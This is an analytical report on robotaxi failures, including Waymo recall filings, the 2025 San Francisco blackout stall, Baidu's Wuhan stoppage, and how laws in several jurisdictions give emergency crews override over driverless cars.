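The count of failures may be incomplete. Waymo paused freeway driving in May because of the seven Bay Area incidents and unspecified "other events". Wilkins mentions a San Francisco couple whose Waymo drove them through a construction zone at dangerous speed that month while police chased it. The filing contains nothing about passengers or a chase, so it's impossible to tell whether their ride is one of the seven.

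The chronologies cover the company's own decisions and can leave out pressure from outside. The school-bus filing describes how Waymo's engineers found the fault, its committees met and its safety board decided on a recall. It omits NHTSA's investigation, open since October, and an email in which Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Nobody outside the company can say how much these affected the decision, but describing such a recall only as "voluntary" is incomplete.

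A filing can also come months after a repair begins. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a software fault in 1,212 Waymo cars. Waymo submitted it in May 2025 but had started replacing the software the previous November. Quick repairs are good for safety, but during those six months other developers couldn't use the filing to check their own cars for the same fault.

Even so, the public would know much less without recalls. Waymo gave no details of the construction-zone incidents when it suspended freeway driving in May 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The recall filing lists the dates, places and number of cars.

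NHTSA could make these filings much more useful by also asking for the number of comparable situations the cars had encountered, the tests the remedy had passed, and an update after six months on whether the fault had returned. Companies would object that some of this is confidential, and encounters with something as vague as heavy smoke may be hard to count exactly. But companies should at least be able to estimate the number of encounters with school buses and freeway closures.

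Zoox's filing lists getting in the way of first responders as a safety risk, alongside the risk of a crash. Waymo's filings on its school-bus, flood and construction faults describe the danger only as collisions or loss of control.

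## Fleets that stopped all at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

At most seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day, but far more robotaxis stopped in the road in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. In San Francisco, many of the cars had sent requests to people and were waiting for replies. In Wuhan, the police blamed a "system failure", but the public has not received a fuller explanation.

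### San Francisco by the clock

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, according to Fortune. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, and from texts and statements collected in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

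| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city |
| About 5:00 pm | The cars' requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
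| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear, and were before 7 pm |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

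Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count can also include cars held up by ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without such a delay. The software therefore handled most dark signals, but the remaining cases were enough to block streets.

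In about 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to fetch it in at least 63. According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city also struggled to reach Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told the hearing that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She said problems with the cars began almost immediately, whereas Waymo says they began at about 5 pm. If she is right, Waymo took several hours to suspend its service after the problems began, rather than one.

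Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their remote agents. Waymo's explanation, that the agents couldn't answer requests fast enough, fits the evidence better, because most of the cars started moving again without anyone going to them. But this is the company's own account, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It is also unclear why requests surged at 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Waymo says the cars were meeting more dark signals by then. The sun had also just set, which may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge, though this is only a guess.

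### How a queue can stop 750 cars

As an invented example of how quickly this can happen, suppose 1,000 cars share 25 remote assistants and each request takes one minute to answer. The assistants can then answer 25 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day each car makes one request an hour, or about 17 a minute across the whole fleet, so the assistants can keep up.

In a blackout, each car makes a request after every 10 minutes of driving. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 100 requests a minute, four times what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until only 250 cars are still moving, because 250 cars make 25 requests a minute. The other 750 are standing still. The assistants need 40 minutes to get through all 1,000 cars, and each car spends 10 of those minutes driving, so:

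wait = 1,000/25 − 10 = 30 minutes

When the cars send requests at six times the usual rate, the wait rises from about one minute to 30. Trouble starts at about one request per 40 minutes of driving, only one and a half times the usual rate. If the surge begins suddenly, about 470 cars are standing still after 10 minutes.

| What changes | Wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 750 |
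| 50 assistants instead of 25 | 10 minutes | 500 |
| One request per 20 minutes of driving | 20 minutes | 500 |
| Both of these | About 1 minute | About 50 |
| Half the cars leave before the surge | 10 minutes | 250 |
| Twice as many cars, still 25 assistants | 70 minutes | 1,750 |

Doubling the staff or halving the number of questions still leaves half the fleet stopped, but doing both nearly eliminates the queue. Solving the problem with staff alone would take more than 90 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company could instead keep extra people on call, provided they could start within minutes.

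Withdrawing cars has little downside, but it has to happen early because a car waiting for an assistant's answer can't leave. Once 750 cars are stuck, 25 assistants need half an hour to answer them all, even if every car then parks and needs no more help. Cars driving to a depot may also have to cross more dark traffic signals and request more help.

The last row of the table supports a proposal by Koopman and another safety expert, Missy Cummings. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that they want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Waymo's arrangements for its planned fleet of 20,000 cars matter more than whether its 2025 arrangements were adequate.

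The calculation leaves out cars that block each other, which the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout and described in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If five cars are in a line and only the first has room to move, answering the other four first wastes four minutes. A better system would first answer the car whose move would clear the most road. Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage would. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a way to prioritise operational problems.

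### Bad management or a bad place to wait?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to be at fault. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports his criticism of the delay, since Waymo had power cuts at its own facilities by 3 pm but kept its service open for almost three more hours.

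Waymo told the hearing that it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but Waymo could have finished the trips in progress while refusing new ones, which would have removed cars from the streets gradually without stranding anyone mid-trip.

Smith is more concerned with what a car does while it waits. In his view, a pause in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a safe stop. He wants SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, to set minimum requirements for a safe stop. He says a car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3, in which a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, in which the system has to reach safety by itself. Smith wrote that he didn't know exactly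 what Waymo's cars do while they wait for help.

I think Smith's criticism is the more basic one. If the 750 cars in the illustration were waiting at the kerb, their passengers would be annoyed, but a fire engine could get past, whether the delay came from too few assistants, a broken network or something nobody had foreseen. A car at a crowded junction often has no free kerb within reach, however, so the early withdrawal Koopman recommends would still be necessary.

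William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to go without the extra check. Whether that would be safe depends partly on how often the agents told a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't published. If they refused one request in 1,000, the check mostly added delay, but if they refused one in 50, dropping it could send cars into junctions at dangerous moments.

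Waymo's main remedy is close to what Riggs suggested. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, one of its managers told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These are good changes because they reduce the number of requests and give Waymo more time to withdraw cars.

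This remedy only addresses dark signals, though. After an earthquake, cars might also need help with rubble, fallen wires and people in the road. And because the message goes to many cars at once, an error in it could cause many of them to make the same mistake. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, have called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews as well as a shortage of remote assistants. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, which could test such plans before another blackout.

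Waymo was slow to release the facts. On 9 January its representative refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company published both, but argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address. At the hearing in March it apologised and took full responsibility for its poor communication on the evening of the blackout. It still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

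### A crowd on the Fourth of July

Waymos blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, this time without a blackout. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and the jam trapped shuttle buses. In The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of charge while they waited, so crews had to tow them.

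The fix for dark signals could not have helped here. This event was easier to prepare for than a power cut because its date was known in advance. A long wait can drain a car's battery, as happened here, so a company that withdraws its cars late may need tow trucks as well as remote assistants. Lurie later asked the state to set standards for how driverless cars perform in extraordinary conditions.

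### Wuhan by the clock

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that Baidu's driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so 100 cars would be at most a tenth of its local fleet.

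*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. About half an hour later, an automated voice gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the door but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. The trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

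The emergency button worked for some passengers and not for others. FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site, describes a passenger who saw a message promising help within five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the button and got an answer within seconds. He then left the car on foot. 凤凰网 reports that another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service.

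Early the next morning the police said that nobody was hurt and that the probable cause was a system failure, although videos showed other cars hitting stopped ones from behind. More specific explanations are conjecture. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a safe stop in each car. Some Chinese reports state as fact that a cloud system failed, but they don't cite an official finding.

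The passengers' accounts don't fit a complete loss of contact. Some emergency calls got through, and Lu's car left the main carriageway after its emergency system responded. Those calls may have used a separate connection, so Zhu could still be right about the driving system.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, Baidu could add a second network or let them pull over without a connection. If a central computer sent them a bad command, a second network would not have helped, because it would have carried the same command.

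On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. By early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the repairs, according to FintecDaily. Several Apollo Go cars had also stalled and blocked traffic in Wuhan in July 2024, so the company had some warning.

### Why reliable cars can make an unreliable fleet

In its coverage of Wuhan, the Chinese technology site 36Kr, as reported by the South Korean newspaper ETNews, pointed out that a safe stop can be right for one car and still create a new danger when dozens of cars stop at once.

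Average reliability figures, like average crash rates, don't show this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one car is stuck at any moment, which a city can easily tolerate, and the chance of 100 being stuck at once is practically zero. Over a year, these failures add up to 8,760 hours of stopped cars.

Now suppose that one shared fault also stops 100 cars for two hours once a year. That adds only 200 hours, or about 2%, to the total stopped time, but those two hours could account for nearly all the harm to emergency services. A regulator therefore needs to know the largest number of cars stopped at once as well as the total stopped time.

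Companies can split a fleet so that a fault in their own systems reaches only some of the cars. They can install new software on a few cars first, or connect different groups of cars to separate servers and mobile networks. If a single central fault stopped the cars in Wuhan, splitting the fleet might have kept most of them moving.

Splitting the fleet helps much less in a blackout, which affects every car in the area whatever server it uses. A blackout can also affect the backups. In San Francisco, the same fire darkened the signals, cut power at Waymo's facilities and filled the streets with traffic that made stalled cars harder to reach. Waymo says its practice of asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but those had not required so many answers at once. The most useful protection against a blackout is to limit how many cars can get stuck in one district, by withdrawing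 them early or keeping them out.

### China stops issuing permits, then starts again

Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the next day, except where the power was still out. China responded much more strongly. In April 2026, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out full reviews and improve safety monitoring, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human help. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new test projects or expand to new cities.

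These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the ministries didn't respond to its questions. The halt applied only to new permits, so other companies' existing services continued. Regulators had paused approvals at least once before in connection with Baidu, for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

The halt ended after regulators finished their review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, Xpeng received permission for a demonstration service throughout Guangzhou, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026). The permit lets its robotaxis carry paying passengers, according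 to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Baidu's own return to Wuhan was slower. Residents saw its cars back on the road in early July, some with safety drivers, and from early August people could book rides in three districts outside the busiest parts of the city. Restarting on simpler roads is sensible because another stoppage there would block less traffic. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network faults, power failures and hacking among the known risks. Ordering a ride counts as accepting them, but that acceptance doesn't cover other drivers stuck behind a stopped car.

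*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts the Chinese halt with the lack of federal regulation in the United States after the San Francisco blackout. A member of Congress has since proposed a bill on hotlines and training for first responders, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026). China's response was faster and more forceful. It limited how many cars another fault could stop while officials investigated, but it also held back companies whose cars had kept running.

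In San Francisco, the regulator's questions and the public hearing produced a timeline, a count of stops and a list of repairs, which other cities and companies can use. If China's officials learned what went wrong in Wuhan, they have not told the public, so a foreign city considering Apollo Go can't check whether the same fault could stop its cars.

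## Emergency crews and the legal requirements for human override

Emergency crews can try to move a stopped robotaxi by phoning its operator, signaling to the car by hand, or climbing in and driving it away. Any of these overrides can fail. During San Francisco's blackout, firefighters met robotaxis that wouldn't move, and city staff struggled to reach Waymo by phone. The laws on who must provide these overrides are mostly new and vary widely by place.

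### Eleven published incidents

Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents and sort them by the part of the driving software that seems to have failed. Five come from a single hearing at the California Assembly, and the rest come from news reports, a city transport agency and a court case. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the list leaves out emergency scenes that cars handled well.

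| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | 6 | Cars that pulled over in a storm partly blocked a ramp |
| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in North Beach |

The counts add up to 18 because seven incidents appear under two headings.

Outsiders can only infer these causes from what the cars did. For example, the North Beach stoppage counts as a control failure, although Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network, which isn't part of the driving software. One event may also appear twice. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights, and it moved off when the officer walked away. Cruise, its operator, said the car was looking for a safer place to stop. Two years later, a witness at the hearing described a car that drove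 away from police during a stop, which could well be the same incident.

A robotaxi blocked an ambulance during the 2026 Austin shooting, an incident also covered under perception and planning. Emergency workers got past by taking the wheel, but some newer robotaxis don't have one.

In another case, from 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and blocked a fire engine. Tandon and colleagues blame the robot's failure to recognise an emergency vehicle. Such a robot is far smaller than a car, but it has no seat or steering wheel, so a crew has to push it aside or wait for it to move.

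Fire departments' logs are better evidence than news reports, because crews record obstructions that journalists don't hear about. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators in August 2023 that her department had logged about 55 robotaxi incidents that year. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Texas transport department, reports that Austin has published a dashboard of incidents. But logs depend on busy people filling in forms and, like recall filings, they don't give a failure rate.

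Fire departments and robotaxi companies already have the data to measure how often robotaxis obstruct emergency crews, but they would need to combine it. A fire department knows the time and address of every call, and a robotaxi company knows where its cars were. Matching these records would show how often a car came within, say, 100 metres of an active scene and how often it then got in the way.

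### When the officer disappears behind a bus

Waymo filed a recall over police hand signals on 19 November 2026. Cars with software older than a 17 September update could stop at a hand signal but then move off, and might enter the junction without permission, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view.

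This most likely happened because the software treated the instruction as valid only while it could detect the person giving it, whereas a human driver remembers the raised hand and waits. A 12-metre bus passing at 20 km/h would hide an officer for about two seconds. In that time, a car pulling away at 2 m/s² moves four metres, enough to put its front end into the junction.

Waymo finished installing the update across its fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In 2024, NHTSA had already asked the company about cars that failed to follow instructions from police, other emergency workers or crossing guards.

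A car that remembers the instruction could wait indefinitely after the officer has left, becoming an obstruction itself. One reasonable design would hold the car until somebody waves it on, and contact a remote agent if the officer has been out of sight for half a minute. Waymo hasn't explained how its update deals with this.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. This could happen often, even with good software. Suppose one in 100 people who wave at a car has authority to direct traffic, and the software recognises 95% of these people but wrongly identifies 1% of the others as authorised. Of 10,000 people who wave, it correctly identifies 95 as authorised and wrongly identifies 99, so more than half of the people it identifies as authorised are not.

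That error rate is tolerable for a signal to stop, since an unnecessary stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, but it is far too high for a signal to drive through a red light. Cars should therefore need much stronger evidence to go than to stop, such as a uniform, a police car with its lights on, or other traffic obeying the same person.

Police also direct traffic without hand signals. Hogan describes the "traffic break" used on California freeways, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back. Rivers reports that in November a Waymo tried to pass a patrol car doing this and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. With no sign or cone present, the Waymo had to infer from the patrol car's movements that passing was forbidden, and better recognition of hand signals wouldn't have helped it do that.

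### The letter of 8 July 2026

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars less than three weeks after a Zoox car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones.

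Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", an excuse he evidently expected, and that a car that can't deal with them has a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that term for the weaknesses that ISO 21448 covers, in systems that work as designed. The classification matters legally because it brings the problem closer to a safety defect, for which NHTSA can demand a recall.

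Tandon and colleagues seem to disagree with him that such scenes aren't rare, since they call them rare scenarios that training data covers badly. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish how often a single driver meets these scenes from how often a fleet does. Suppose a car meets an active emergency scene once every 20,000 miles. A typical American driver would meet one every year or two, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet 200 a week. If the fleet handled 99% of them well, it would still get in somebody's way about twice a week, and a fleet five times as large would do so about ten times a week.

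Emergency scenes differ in their details. A fire engine parked across two lanes is common, but a fire engine, a hose, thick smoke and an officer waving traffic onto the pavement may never have occurred together in a company's data. Morrison's argument is a good reason to require competence at ordinary emergency scenes, but a weaker reason to expect perfect behaviour at all of them. The letter also doesn't include the number of incidents or compare it with how often human drivers obstruct emergency crews.

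Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* notes that it isn't clear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing, and that the agency had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, though it often opens such investigations. The letter named no company, but Axios thought Waymo was clearly the target. Waymo declined to comment.

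NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July. In an interview published in mid-July, Morrison said interference was "not acceptable", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis away.

On 30 July the agency announced a package of measures, most of them meant to speed up deployment. It allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years, and it opened a process for new safety guidance that will cover emergency crews. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary of the package, lists no commitments from the developers, so it is hard to judge what the meetings achieved. They didn't end the problem, since the Waymo that tried to pass the traffic break did so four months after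 the letter.

### Six kinds of override

"Human override" can mean six different things, which apply to different people. The times below are rough estimates, except where a law or an official record gives a figure.

| Override | Who holds it | Speed | Needs a network? | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signals | Police, firefighters, crossing guards | Seconds | No | Impostors stop a car or wave it into danger |
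| Moving the car by hand | Anyone on the spot who can get in | A minute or more | Sometimes, to unlock the car or switch off its software | Theft |
| Staffed telephone line | Crews ask, the company acts | 30 seconds to answer under the newest rules, 53 minutes on hold in San Francisco | Yes | Callers pretend to be police |
| Remote stop | The company | Seconds after the decision | Yes | A hacker or a mistaken command stops many cars |
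| Order to leave or avoid an area | Officials issue it, the company carries it out | Two minutes under California law | Yes | The area is too large, or the order lasts too long |
| Withdrawal of a fleet | The company or a regulator | Hours or days | Yes, for cars already on the road | Officials or rivals use safety as a pretext |

Hand signals are the fastest of these, and they still work when the mobile network is down. In a large disaster they may be the only override most crews have, so the November recall is more serious than its single reported collision suggests.

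The telephone line, the remote stop and the area order are much more likely to fail together if they all rely on the same mobile network. If that network has a 10% chance of failing in a disaster, all three would fail together in one disaster out of ten. With independent connections that each had a 10% chance of failing, that would happen in one disaster out of 1,000.

Emergency crews will soon find it harder to move driverless cars by hand. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in these vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without the usual controls. Passengers don't need those controls because they aren't supposed to drive, but the emergency workers in Austin moved a robotaxi by steering it. NHTSA has complained about crews having to move robotaxis, yet its proposal would make it easier to build ones they can't drive.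 A car without a steering wheel needs another way for crews to move it, such as a release that lets two people push it or a plug-in controller that works at walking pace.

Taking control of a driverless car isn't simple, even when it has a steering wheel. According to Tandon and colleagues, San Francisco's transport agency complained that crews had to follow complicated steps to take over. Trefz and colleagues catalogued the companies' plans for working with emergency crews and wrote a guide to help crews recognise each vehicle and respond to it. An officer who finds a stalled robotaxi has to identify the company it belongs to before knowing which instructions apply.

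A company could meet the deadline for its telephone line by answering every call within 30 seconds and still take 20 minutes to free the car. A better rule would also require companies to measure the time until the road is clear and to report on the slowest cases.

A remote stop is useful when a car is heading into a fire or driving erratically. It doesn't help a blocked ambulance, because the car in its way has already stopped. It also has the greatest potential for harm, since someone who gained access to it could deliberately recreate the Wuhan stoppage.

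An area order needs a generous margin, partly because the person who draws the boundary may have only a rough idea of where the fire is. Cars also keep moving before the order takes effect. At 25 mph, a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is well outside the boundary when an official sends the order may reach the scene before then. Cars already inside are a harder problem. Telling them all to leave could send them down the road that fire engines are using, and a car waiting for a remote agent can't leave at all.

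Withdrawing a whole fleet is too slow for the first hour of an emergency, unless the company starts before anyone asks. Even California's freeway ban took two days. Withdrawal is the strongest protection against a recurring fault, but it is also the easiest to overuse, because officials are blamed when an ambulance is blocked and rarely when passengers lose rides.

### What the laws require

| Place | Law and date | Human override |
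|---|---|---|
| California | Assembly Bill 1777, duties from 1 July 2026 | Emergency telephone line, voice link in each car, area orders |
| Texas | Senate Bill 2807, permission needed from 28 May 2026 | Plan for emergency crews; the state can suspend a company |
| United States | Federal performance standards, planned by January 2029 | Not yet decided |
| Germany | Autonomous driving law, in force since 28 July 2021 | A technical supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre |
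| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, full operation planned for late 2027 | Licensed operator; police powers adapted to cars without drivers |
| UN member countries that adopt it | Regulation on automated driving systems, expected in January 2027 | Mainly left to national law |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 14, main duties from December 2027 | A person can intervene or stop the system, but the article doesn't directly cover cars |

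California's law gives emergency officials the most direct power. Companies must staff an emergency line and fit each car with a device that lets a crew beside it talk to a remote worker. When an official sends an area order, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. State regulations also require companies to answer calls within 30 seconds. An ordinary traffic ticket needs a driver, so police can instead issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These rules took effect after the blackout of December 2025 and were in force three days before Waymos jammed the car park at the Fourth of July fireworks.

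Texas relies more on planning and on the state's power to withdraw permission. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, introduced after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. These rules give companies a strong reason to avoid repeated incidents, but they do little for a paramedic who needs a car moved immediately. A 2017 Texas law also stops cities from regulating automated vehicles, which helps explain why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep away from schools at pick-up time.

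There is no binding federal standard yet for how a driverless car must behave around emergency crews. Morrison wants a standard for driving behaviour in general, with tests, before the presidential term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release issued with the July letter, explains that such standards must meet strict legal requirements for objectivity. A manufacturer must be able to know for certain whether its car passes.

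That requirement is fair to manufacturers but suits emergencies poorly. An objective test might use a dummy officer that raises an arm at a fixed distance in good light, and a car could pass every time yet still ignore a firefighter waving a torch. Testers could reduce this problem by drawing gestures, clothing and lighting at random from a published range, so that companies know the limits of the test but can't prepare for one particular scene. The timetable is also tight, because NHTSA's three-year research partnership on the standard, with a body linked to the engineering society SAE, probably runs past January 2029.

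Guidance will come sooner but won't be binding. The last federal guidance dates from 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* describes a plan to publish new drafts one chapter at a time, with at least a year for comments, before combining them into a final document.

The federal government has a quicker power over some vehicles. A company whose car lacks a required part needs an exemption, and NHTSA used to fix any conditions for the vehicle's whole life. Under NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency puts operating conditions in a separate authorisation that it can change quickly, to allow more as the technology improves or to respond to a safety problem. In principle, it could bar an exempt fleet from freeways overnight. But this power covers only cars that need an exemption,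 such as Zoox's. It does not cover Waymo's fleet, the country's largest, because those cars have ordinary controls.

German law relies on a technical supervisor, a person, usually working for the operator, who can deactivate the vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop itself in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights.

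That rule is sensible for one vehicle, but if a city's mobile network failed, it could stop every car in a fleet within minutes. Overloaded networks and overloaded remote staff have already stopped cars elsewhere. Requiring the "safest place possible" helps only if the cars can find such places and regulators count keeping a fire engine's path clear as part of safety. A better rule might let a car that has lost its link but is otherwise working normally finish its trip or drive to a parking place.

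The UK's Act requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board, and it adapts police powers to stop and direct traffic so that they work for vehicles without a driver. Much of the detail will come in later regulations. The planned UN regulation covers vehicle approval, which involves tests, a safety case and an audit of how the company manages safety. It can make driverless cars better at recognising emergency vehicles, but it can't determine whether a fire chief may close a district to driverless cars.

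Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal text on human oversight, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, disregard its output, and stop it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article affects driverless cars only indirectly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle rules, which must take these requirements into account when next updated. It applies more directly to software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, and to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers settled on 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

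The phrase about a safe state has the same weakness as the usual definition of a safe stop. Dispatch software that halts during a wildfire is in a safe state only if people can take over at once, which requires enough trained dispatchers and a current list of where every ambulance is.

These laws differ mostly in who gets the override. Germany and the EU give it mainly to staff of the organisation that runs the system, Texas gives it to a state agency, and California also gives some of it to the officials at the emergency. Only California sets a deadline that someone outside the company can trigger. Its approach seems the best of the four for a blocked ambulance, though it needs a working phone network.

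### Warehouses have a lock instead of a hotline

In a warehouse, the employer and the people on the floor control the override. Machines there don't have to interpret hand signals or clear a public road, so the law concentrates on making them stop, as with the remote stop in the EU's machinery rules, and stay stopped. The United States has no workplace safety standard specifically for robots, but a general rule in force since 1990 covers people who repair machines. Before they start, they must cut off the machine's power and put a lock on the switch, which normally only the person who fitted it may remove.

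This is slower than a stop button, but unlike every override for driverless cars, it works without a network and can't be cancelled remotely by mistake. A similar device would suit a stalled robotaxi. A firefighter could turn a switch before working beside the car, and no remote agent could turn it back.

Warehouse rules do much less for outside fire crews. At Andover, crews had to rely on Ocado's system to stop the robots. A warehouse could give crews their own master switch at the entrance, with a light that shows whether the power is really off.

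Neither the main standard for driverless warehouse vehicles nor the rules for driverless cars cover delivery robots on pavements. In the United States, many of these robots come under state laws on "personal delivery devices", which were written mostly with pedestrians in mind. The incident in which a robot blocked a fire engine suggests that these laws also need a rule about emergency vehicles, and perhaps a requirement that robots have a handle so crews can move them.

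### One national rule or many local ones

Driverless-car companies want one federal framework instead of varying state and local rules. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy agrees, and in a letter to Congress on 22 July 2026, quoted by Fischer, he asked for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law.

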